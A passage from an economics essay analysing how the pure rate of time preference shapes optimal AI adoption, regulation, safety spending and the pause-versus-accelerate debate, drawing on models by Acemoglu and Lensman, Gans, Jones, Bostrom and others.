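| 5% | 36 | 32 |
| 4% (the published case) | 43 | 59 |
| 3% | 61 | not defined |
| 2.7% | 83 | not defined |

Acemoglu and Lensman emphasise the surprising result that it can be optimal to adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because the potential damage grows with its capabilities. In their example, at a ρ of 4 percent, full adoption takes 59 years for the faster-improving technology and 43 for the slower-improving one. At 5 percent, the economy finishes adopting the faster-improving technology first.

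The model does not work for a near-zero ρ. It requires ρ to exceed g_N, because below that the value of future output is infinite. As ρ falls towards g_N, the share of sectors that should have adopted AI by any given date falls to zero, so the limit is close to a permanent pause. This limit depends heavily on the assumption that an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich society as to a poor one (γ = 0). Under that assumption, a 4 percent interest rate implies a ρ of 4 percent. With logarithmic utility and 2 percent growth, the same interest rate would imply a ρ of 2 percent, which this model does not allow.

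Patience matters much less if the harm is small enough for AI's productivity gains to eventually exceed it. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman extend the model to damage smaller than a sector's output. If damage takes half of what a sector produces with AI, and AI improves at 2.6 percent a year, even harmful AI would outperform the old technology after about 115 years. Being stuck with it would therefore cause only a temporary loss, and the planner can still compare the options when ρ is near zero. The sector should adopt after 8.5 years at a ρ of 4 percent and after 18 years at 0.1 percent.

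The appendix also covers damage that stays fixed as AI improves. If both technologies start with the same output, AI that improves at 2.6 percent a year takes about 80 years to outgrow a yearly damage of three times initial output. Acemoglu and Lensman find much faster adoption in this case, and faster still if AI improves more quickly. A lower ρ still slows adoption, because the planner gives more weight to the decades before AI outgrows the damage.

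Private firms adopt too early in the model because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that bear the square root of the social damage, or about 2.2 when the full damage is 5. At a ρ of 4 percent and AI improvement of 2.6 percent, all firms have adopted after 31 years. A planner who counted the full damage would take 43 years at the same ρ, and would finish in 31 only if ρ were about 6 percent. In this example, ignoring harm to others therefore changes the finishing date as much as adding about two percentage points to ρ.

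A tax on use can correct the firms' choices, but the regulator needs a value of ρ to set it. The optimal tax is proportional to 1/(ρ − g_N), so lowering ρ from 4 to 3 percent makes it 3.5 times as high. The regulator could instead ban AI for a fixed period in the most dangerous sectors, but the best length for the ban also depends on ρ.

### Evidence that comes only from use

Gans argues that some harms cannot show up in a laboratory because they depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once millions use it. Generative AI may discourage students at first but later give them better ways to learn. A regulator who waits for proof of safety before allowing any use would learn little about these effects.

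In the model, each unit of AI use brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner believes AI is harmful with probability p and chooses a level of use between 0 and 1 in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the level of use in that period. The planner weights the second period by a discount factor β, which rises towards 1 as ρ falls.

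Suppose first that people can stop using AI. Full use in the first period reveals the truth, so the planner keeps AI only if it is harmless. Expected welfare is b − pd + β(1 − p)b, and trying AI is worthwhile when

p ≤ (1 + β)b / (d + βb)

(The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from its own expression for welfare.) Gans does not report how the limit varies with ρ, but the limit always rises with β, so a more patient planner will try AI at a higher probability of harm. If the damage is three times the benefit and each period lasts ten years, the limit is 47 percent when ρ is 3 percent and 50 percent when ρ is 0.1 percent. Without learning, it would be 33 percent.

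Patience has a small effect here only because both periods are the same length. A trial might instead last a year and inform every later decision. If harmful AI does damage 100 times the benefit, a planner who learned nothing from a trial would accept at most a 1 percent chance of harm. The table gives the highest chance of harm the planner would accept when a one-year trial guides all later use, first if people can stop using AI and then if they cannot.

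| Can people stop using AI? | ρ = 3% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25% | 50% | 91% |
| No | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

If people can stop using AI, the planner risks one bad year to make a better decision about every later year, and that trade is far more attractive to a patient planner. In the published version of the paper, Gans (2025) also stresses that reversibility strengthens the case for early adoption.

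If people cannot stop, any use in the first period continues forever. The planner can still decide whether to expand. Using AI at a level x reveals a harm with probability x, and the discovery helps only with the remaining 1 − x, so the value of learning is proportional to x(1 − x). This is greatest when half of the possible use has begun. In the original two-period model, the best first-period level is

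x = ½ + (b − pd) / (2βp(d − b))

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1 and some adoption is better than none. A lower ρ raises β and moves x towards one half. An optimistic planner, who would adopt AI even without learning anything more, therefore adopts less when more patient. A pessimistic planner, who would otherwise refuse it, adopts more. With damage three times the benefit and ten-year periods, lowering ρ from 3 to 0.1 percent reduces first-period use from 84 to 75 percent if the chance of harm is 25 percent. If the chance of harm is 35 percent, use rises from 45 to 46 percent.

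Pessimists should adopt over a narrower range than the draft indicates. At a ρ of 0.1 percent, the draft's limit for this example is a 43 percent chance of harm, but that figure omits the comparison with never adopting. Including that comparison lowers the limit to 38 percent.

Gans suggests that with more than two periods, the planner might start small and expand after several rounds of good news. Patience would then matter again, even if nobody could stop using AI. Suppose the damage is 100 times the benefit, and the planner could hold use at 1 percent of its full level, with a 1 percent chance each year of discovering any harm. The largest acceptable probability of harm would then be about 2 percent at a ρ of 3 percent and 33 percent at a ρ of 0.1 percent. At a 33 percent probability of harm, the planner with a ρ of 0.1 percent would keep use at 1 percent for about 600 years before expanding.

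Gans also considers the case where evidence about the danger arrives even if no one uses AI, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The next table shows how a lower ρ changes first-period adoption in each version of Gans's model.

| Source of evidence | People can stop using AI | People cannot stop using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Makes a trial more attractive | Optimists adopt less, pessimists adopt more |
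| Time | No effect | Optimists adopt less, pessimists still wait |

Both papers could be right about different harms. Time and laboratory work may expose a flaw in a model that helps with biological weapons, while only wide use will show how AI affects schools or elections. A trial is useful only if the first sign of harm comes early enough to act on. The case for learning from use is therefore weak when the risk is extinction, because nobody would survive to apply what was learned.

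Developers can sometimes learn from limited use before a full release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that regulators choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, and after a trial use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. If a full release would be hard to undo, a lower ρ favours the trial, because the delay is short and the better decision affects all later outcomes.

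### Speed limits that allow for the worst case

A regulator may not know what an AI company has learned or how much it cares about harm to others. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that works reasonably well whatever the company has learned and however much it cares. In their model, evidence arrives both as time passes and as the technology expands, and nobody can reverse an expansion. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may gain more than society if things go well, or suffer less if they go badly.

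Their solution is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator limits the technology to the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own evidence, and it updates the limit as evidence arrives. The company may go slower. In the worst case, the company knows nothing extra and goes as fast as the limit allows, so society does as well as it would have under the regulator's own plan. If a company that is more willing to take risks than society stays below the limit, it has probably seen bad news or expects to learn something by waiting, and society benefits from its caution.

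Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule has a better worst case than the speed limit. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only rule with an equally good worst case that the regulator would never later want to replace. The result still holds if waiting gives society time to make the technology safer.

Even with the guarantee, the limit depends on ρ, because the regulator calculates it by maximising discounted welfare. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that learning by waiting is "costly because we are impatient". They also assume that the company discounts at the same rate as the regulator, so the guarantee covers many kinds of company, but not one that is less patient than society.

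Their general model does not determine whether a lower ρ tightens or loosens the limit, because evidence from use and evidence from time can have opposite effects. If regulators set the limit by solving the irreversible version of Gans's model with a 25 percent chance of harm, the first limit would be 84 percent of full use for an impatient regulator with a ρ of 3 percent, and 75 percent for a patient one with a ρ of 0.1 percent. Either regulator would lose less than 1 percent of expected welfare by adopting the other's limit. But in the earlier example with a one-year trial, reversible use and damage 100 times the benefit, the patient regulator would allow full use and the impatient one would allow none if the chance of harm were 50 percent.

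### Limits on risk and delay

Gan studies two promises instead of a single measure of welfare. The first limits the chance of catastrophe each month, and the second limits how late any advance in AI can arrive. The plan designed to keep both promises lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent and gives up 13 percent of five years' AI services. Under this plan, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year and all its spare computing power into safety after that, so customers get nothing for 30 months.

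The risk is 8 percent if the productivity of safety research is 69 percent of Gan's central estimate, the lowest level at which this plan keeps both promises. At the central estimate, the risk is 2 percent. If productivity is below 57 percent of the estimate, no plan can keep both.

Gan reports risk and lost services separately, without converting one into the other. The calculation discounts services at 3 percent a year, but lowering that rate to 0.1 percent only changes the loss over five years from about 13 to 12 percent. The choice of period matters far more, because over two years customers lose all services. A regulator who judges the plan by its first two years in effect gives no weight to later services, which is an extreme form of impatience.

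Some policies can be compared without choosing a value for ρ. At the central estimate of productivity, a company that does 7.5 months of safety research first can meet the same ceiling and deadline as one that does 12 months first, and its customers lose 4.1 percent of services instead of 5 percent. A regulator who cares only about meeting those limits and protecting services can choose the shorter period.

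But the plan that gives up fewer services leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 2 percent for the plan that puts all spare computing power into safety. The regulator must decide whether cutting the risk by six percentage points is worth losing about 9 percent of five years' services. If losing control of AI is again as bad as extinction and humanity is otherwise safe, the reduction in risk is worth 2 years of present utility at a ρ of 3 percent and 60 years at 0.1 percent. Even if AI services were worth as much as everything else people enjoy, the lost services would be worth only about five months of present utility. Both planners should choose the safer plan, and only a ρ above about 13 percent would reverse the choice.

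The two planners could disagree about whether to reduce the risk further. Removing one more percentage point of risk is worth four months of present utility to the planner with a ρ of 3 percent and ten years to the planner with a ρ of 0.1 percent. If that reduction meant losing another five months' worth of services, the first planner would refuse and the second would accept.

Gan's scenario sets its limits without weighing welfare. The one-year deadline comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival country would need to catch up. Gan sets the ceiling on monthly risk so that a company that slows down just enough to meet it uses exactly that year, at the central estimate of productivity. The resulting ceiling is about 4.9 percent a month for three companies together, which by itself would allow a total risk of up to 77 percent over the 30 months of development. A patient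 planner would have good reason to want a lower ceiling, or a limit on total risk, but each halving of the ceiling requires at least another 2.9 months of safety research at the central estimate.

If safety research proves less productive than expected, the regulator may be unable to keep both the risk ceiling and the deadline. At half the central estimate of research productivity, a company that slowed down enough to stay under the ceiling would finish some stages of development 25 months late, and at a quarter of it, 52 months late. The regulator could enforce the ceiling and accept the delay, or keep the deadline and accept more risk. If waiting is otherwise safe, a lower ρ favours keeping the ceiling. If a rival would use the delay to build something more dangerous, a lower ρ might instead strengthen the case for keeping the deadline.

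## Whether time preference separates the accelerate and pause camps

Some people want to deploy advanced AI as soon as possible, and others want a pause. If the two camps differed mainly in how much they discount the future, two planners with the same beliefs about AI but different pure rates of time preference (ρ) should end up on opposite sides. Suppose an impatient planner has a ρ of 3 percent and a patient one has a ρ of 0.1 percent.

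### Two planners with the same beliefs

Both planners think that deploying AI today carries a 5 percent risk of extinction. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. The population would be stable without AI, and a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption. In the cases where AI speeds up growth, the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without it. In the other cases, life without AI stays as good as it is now.

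The planners first choose between deploying AI now and never deploying it. They then get a third option of waiting while safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The percentages in brackets are the largest risk each planner would accept if the choice were now or never.

| What AI would do | Now or never, ρ = 3% | Now or never, ρ = 0.1% | Able to wait, ρ = 3% | Able to wait, ρ = 0.1% |
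|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make life twice as good forever | Deploy (50%) | Deploy (50%) | Deploy now | Wait 22 years |
| Raise growth to 10%, γ = 2 | Deploy (5.5%) | Refuse (0.5%) | Wait 11 years | Wait 45 years |
| Raise growth to 10%, γ = 1 | Deploy (29%) | Deploy (75%) | Deploy now | Wait 19 years |
| Halve mortality, constant birth rate | Deploy (17%) | Deploy (any risk below 100%) | Wait 3 years | Wait 1 year |
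| End an extinction risk of 0.1% a year | Refuse (3%) | Deploy (50%) | Wait 18 years | Wait 16 years |

The view that impatient planners accelerate and patient ones pause fits best when AI brings faster growth and utility is bounded (γ = 2). If the planners cannot wait, the impatient one deploys AI and the patient one refuses. If they can wait, the patient planner waits four times as long, but even the impatient one would rather wait 11 years than deploy now.

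If AI would double the quality of life, the planners agree on the now-or-never choice, because the gains are proportional and ρ cancels out. They still disagree by 22 years about when to deploy, so knowing that both would accept the gamble is not enough to tell that one of them wants a long pause first.

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the patient planner accepts far more risk than the impatient one. If the risk were 50 percent and the choice were now or never, only the patient planner would deploy. But when delay is possible, the patient planner is the one who waits, because a 19-year delay cuts the risk of losing the future from 5 percent to 0.7 percent and takes little from the thousands of years that this planner values.

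Patience favours speed when AI halves mortality and the birth rate stays constant. The population then grows by half a percent a year, so each year of delay makes every later generation half a percent smaller. The patient planner's totals are infinite in this case, so the comparison uses welfare summed to later and later dates. Patience also favours deployment when the world is dangerous without AI. If an AI would only remove a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the patient planner takes the 5 percent gamble that the impatient one refuses. If they can wait, their deployment dates differ by only two years.

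### How much of the gap is curvature

These comparisons keep γ fixed while ρ changes. Matching a 5 percent market return would require γ to rise from 1 to 2 as ρ falls from 3 to 1 percent, and to 2.45 when ρ is 0.1 percent. The next table gives the largest acceptable risk for a singularity, with the combinations of ρ and γ that match the market return in bold.

| Curvature | ρ = 3% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0.1% |
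|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | **any risk below 100%** | any risk below 100% | any risk below 100% |
| γ = 2 | 8.6% | **4.8%** | 0.7% |
| γ = 2.45 | 5.2% | 2.6% | **0.3%** |

Most of the shift from a reckless planner to a very cautious one comes from curvature, though an economist who calculated only the bold figures might attribute it to patience. Raising γ from 1 to 2.45 while leaving ρ at 3 percent lowers the cutoff from 100 to 5.2 percent, which is about 95 percent of the total fall. Lowering ρ then removes the other five percentage points, which still matters because it cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of 15. If ρ falls first, the cutoff doesn't move until γ rises, so curvature accounts for the whole fall.

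Curvature also accounts for most of the fall in the cutoff when AI raises growth to 10 percent. Raising γ alone lowers the cutoff from 29 to 3.5 percent, and also lowering ρ brings it to 0.3 percent.

The two camps might therefore differ in γ more than in ρ. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) gives the 33 percent risk that a planner with logarithmic utility would accept, then asks, "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" Low risk aversion would explain why people who build AI companies are willing to gamble, but their willingness to take business risks is weak evidence about how much everyone else would gain from enormous wealth. Philosophers who choose a near-zero ρ on ethical grounds also do not need to match market returns, so they could combine it with any γ.

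### What people on each side argue

Several advocates of caution use a ρ of zero or close to it. Ord usually works without any pure time preference, and writes that a lengthy delay could be worthwhile if slower development reduced the risk "even a little". This case for a long delay depends on both a low ρ and the assumption that slower development is safer. A patient planner who thought delay would not reduce the risk would have no reason to wait.

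In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's case for protecting the future depends on claims about population as well as time. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites the book for three premises: that a vast number of people may live in the future, that their lives will probably be good, and that a future with more good lives is better. Someone who rejects the last premise could set ρ to zero and still think it no great loss if those people never existed.

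A low ρ also has supporters among people who want faster growth. Tyler Cowen, a prominent advocate of economic growth, joined Derek Parfit in arguing against discounting later people's welfare. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model gives one reason to hold both views, because faster progress can shorten the time that civilisation spends at dangerous levels of technology. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, applies that finding to AI and warns that slowing AI progress may be the greatest risk of all. This goes further than the model, in which safety technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. The newsletter also reports that Aschenbrenner expects an international race through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, to create extreme risks.

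In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) defends acceleration mainly for its benefits to billions of people alive today, including faster medical progress. Barnett denies that this reflects impatience or a disregard for later generations, and argues that nobody can predict the effects of AI policy over billions of years, that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction, and that delay would hardly lower the risk.

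Barnett also argues that if AI wiped out humanity, it would probably build its own civilisation, so the far future would not be empty. The planner's formula counts that civilisation as worth nothing. If it were worth half as much as a human one, the largest extinction risk worth accepting to double the quality of life would rise from 50 to 67 percent, whatever the value of ρ.

In two of the essay's examples, Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. If AI would double the quality of life and the risk starts at 10 percent, a planner who counts every generation would agree with both answers at a ρ of 3 percent, but would accept both delays at 0.1 percent. The planner's answer on the ten-year delay changes at a ρ of about 0.25 percent, so an economist with an ordinary market-based rate could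 agree with Barnett without ignoring later generations.

### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom has reached opposite conclusions without changing ρ. With no discounting, his 2003 essay could justify a delay of millions of years, while his 2026 paper mostly recommends short delays. They differ because the essay counts everyone who might ever live and the paper counts only people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day.

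This choice drew more criticism than the discount rates did. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the paper ignores people's concern for later generations and reduces their interests to the length and quality of their own lives. Häggström suspects most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Häggström also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and criticises the paper for not discussing consent.

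Häggström is particularly troubled that immediate deployment is sometimes optimal in the model even at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone. With no discounting, this happens when safety work makes no progress, so waiting doesn't reduce the risk. Raising ρ to 3 percent makes it optimal never to deploy, because most of the extra centuries of life that justified the gamble are far in the future. The same change in ρ has the same effect when the risk is 50 percent and life after deployment is no better than now. An impatient person can therefore support a permanent ban in this model.

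In a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit objected that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that does not end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that he was examining only one part of a larger moral view. He wrote that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had left for future work. He responded to the question of who should decide by saying that studying the consequences of a choice can help whoever makes it.

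Another participant, Habryka, argued that earlier generations who followed the same reasoning would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and might have driven humanity extinct. Bostrom responded that real governments give little weight to people who might live in future millennia. They spend far more on current citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, and often leave debts to their successors. Habryka agreed that people care less about later generations than about themselves, but said that caring less is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

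One commenter estimated how much longer people could wait if they cared a little about later generations. With no discounting, Bostrom's planner waits eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait 11 years and still expect to live for about 1,000 years. Raising the pure rate of time preference from zero to 3 percent lengthens the eight-month wait to only 2.6 years. The 11-year figure is the longest wait people would tolerate rather than the best one, because the commenter assumes that their whole sacrifice goes to delay.

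Others questioned whether deploying superintelligence is the only way to live much longer. One commenter complained that the paper never estimates the chance that ordinary biotechnology will defeat ageing. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer, but said it had been slow so far. He added that if people could somehow become safe, individually and as a civilisation, he would expect the interests of existing people to favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace" of AI development.

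### Safety spending without later generations

Impatience is also a poor reason to neglect safety. Jones calculates that the optimal safety spending for a 1 percent risk of extinction is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, even with no weight given to later generations. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

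In this model, optimal spending depends much more on whose welfare counts than on how patient people are. The baseline uses a ρ of about 1 percent. Solving the model again with the value of a life fixed at $10 million gives optimal spending of 13.7 percent of GDP at a ρ of 3 percent and 16.8 percent at 0.1 percent. Even a ρ of 7 percent would justify spending more than 9 percent of GDP. Counting one later generation, equal in size to today's population, raises optimal spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

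The optimal amount of spending also depends on the size of the risk and how much spending can reduce it. If the initial risk is half as large, optimal spending falls to 8.3 percent of GDP. If spending can eliminate only a fifth of the risk instead of half, optimal spending falls to 5.9 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other uncertain quantities. Average optimal spending was 8.1 percent, but in a third of the simulations the best choice was to spend nothing, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. The average depends on the ranges Jones chose, since nobody knows how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk.

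Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with the cost-benefit methods that US agencies already use. They consider a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion in total, of which up to $10 billion might go to AI safety research and governance. They judge that the programme would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each.

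To be conservative, they assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start, the benefits arrive after ten years, and the discount rate is 7 percent. The benefits are then worth $646 billion, including about $517 billion for Americans alive today. With assumptions they find more reasonable, including a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

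Even with the conservative figures, the programme is worthwhile at any discount rate below about 12 percent, or about 10 percent if only Americans alive today count. These rates apply to money, so they include more than pure time preference. The conclusion is more sensitive to the estimate of risk reduction. If the programme lowered the risk by 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.1, its benefits at a 7 percent rate would be $323 billion, less than its cost.

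Shulman and Thornley think governments should rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because policy based on the overwhelming value of later generations would demand too much of people alive today. It could justify paying researchers to abandon technologies with even tiny risks, or cutting pensions and medical care to fund safety. They argue that voters would reject such a policy, and that one based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Their figures support spending on safety but provide little evidence for or against a long pause, which could also deprive people of cures for disease.

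### Beliefs about risk and safety progress

Some of the strongest support for a pause comes from people who think extinction is very likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence because they think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds it. Bostrom notes that they nevertheless seem to favour building it eventually. At a 95 percent risk, the impatient planner in the first table would refuse every now-or-never offer, and the patient one would accept only the AI that halves mortality and makes the population grow forever.

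The next table separates the effect of ρ from these other disagreements. It gives the optimal delay in years for an AI that would double the quality of life. The calculations that count all generations hold lifespans fixed and include no other extinction risk. Those that count only people alive today use Bostrom's assumptions about lifespans.

| Whose welfare counts | Fall in risk each year | 5% initial risk, ρ = 3% | 5% initial risk, ρ = 0.1% | 50% initial risk, ρ = 3% | 50% initial risk, ρ = 0.1% |
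|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All generations | 1% | 0 | 10 | 29 | 239 |
| All generations | 10% | 0 | 22 | 14 | 44 |
| All generations | 50% | 1.3 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 9.4 |
| People alive today | 10% | 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 9.1 |

When all generations count, a patient planner always waits longer than an impatient planner with the same beliefs. The difference is decades or centuries if the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work is slow, but less than five years if researchers can halve the risk each year. The difference also shrinks when only people alive today count, because mortality gives both planners a reason to hurry.

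Different beliefs about risk can also make an impatient planner wait longer than a patient one. An impatient planner who thinks the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year waits 14 years, while a patient planner who thinks it starts at 5 percent and halves each year waits only six. The length of the wait alone is therefore an unreliable guide to how much a planner cares about the future.

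The dispute between Ord and Barnett is partly about how fast the risk would fall during a delay. Ord expects careful development to be safer. Barnett argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer mainly because people used them widely and fixed problems as they appeared, so a pause would interrupt the learning. That history is a weaker guide to a catastrophe that nobody survives, but early problems with less dangerous systems could still teach developers something. If waiting did not reduce a 5 percent risk, both the patient and the impatient planner would deploy this AI at once.
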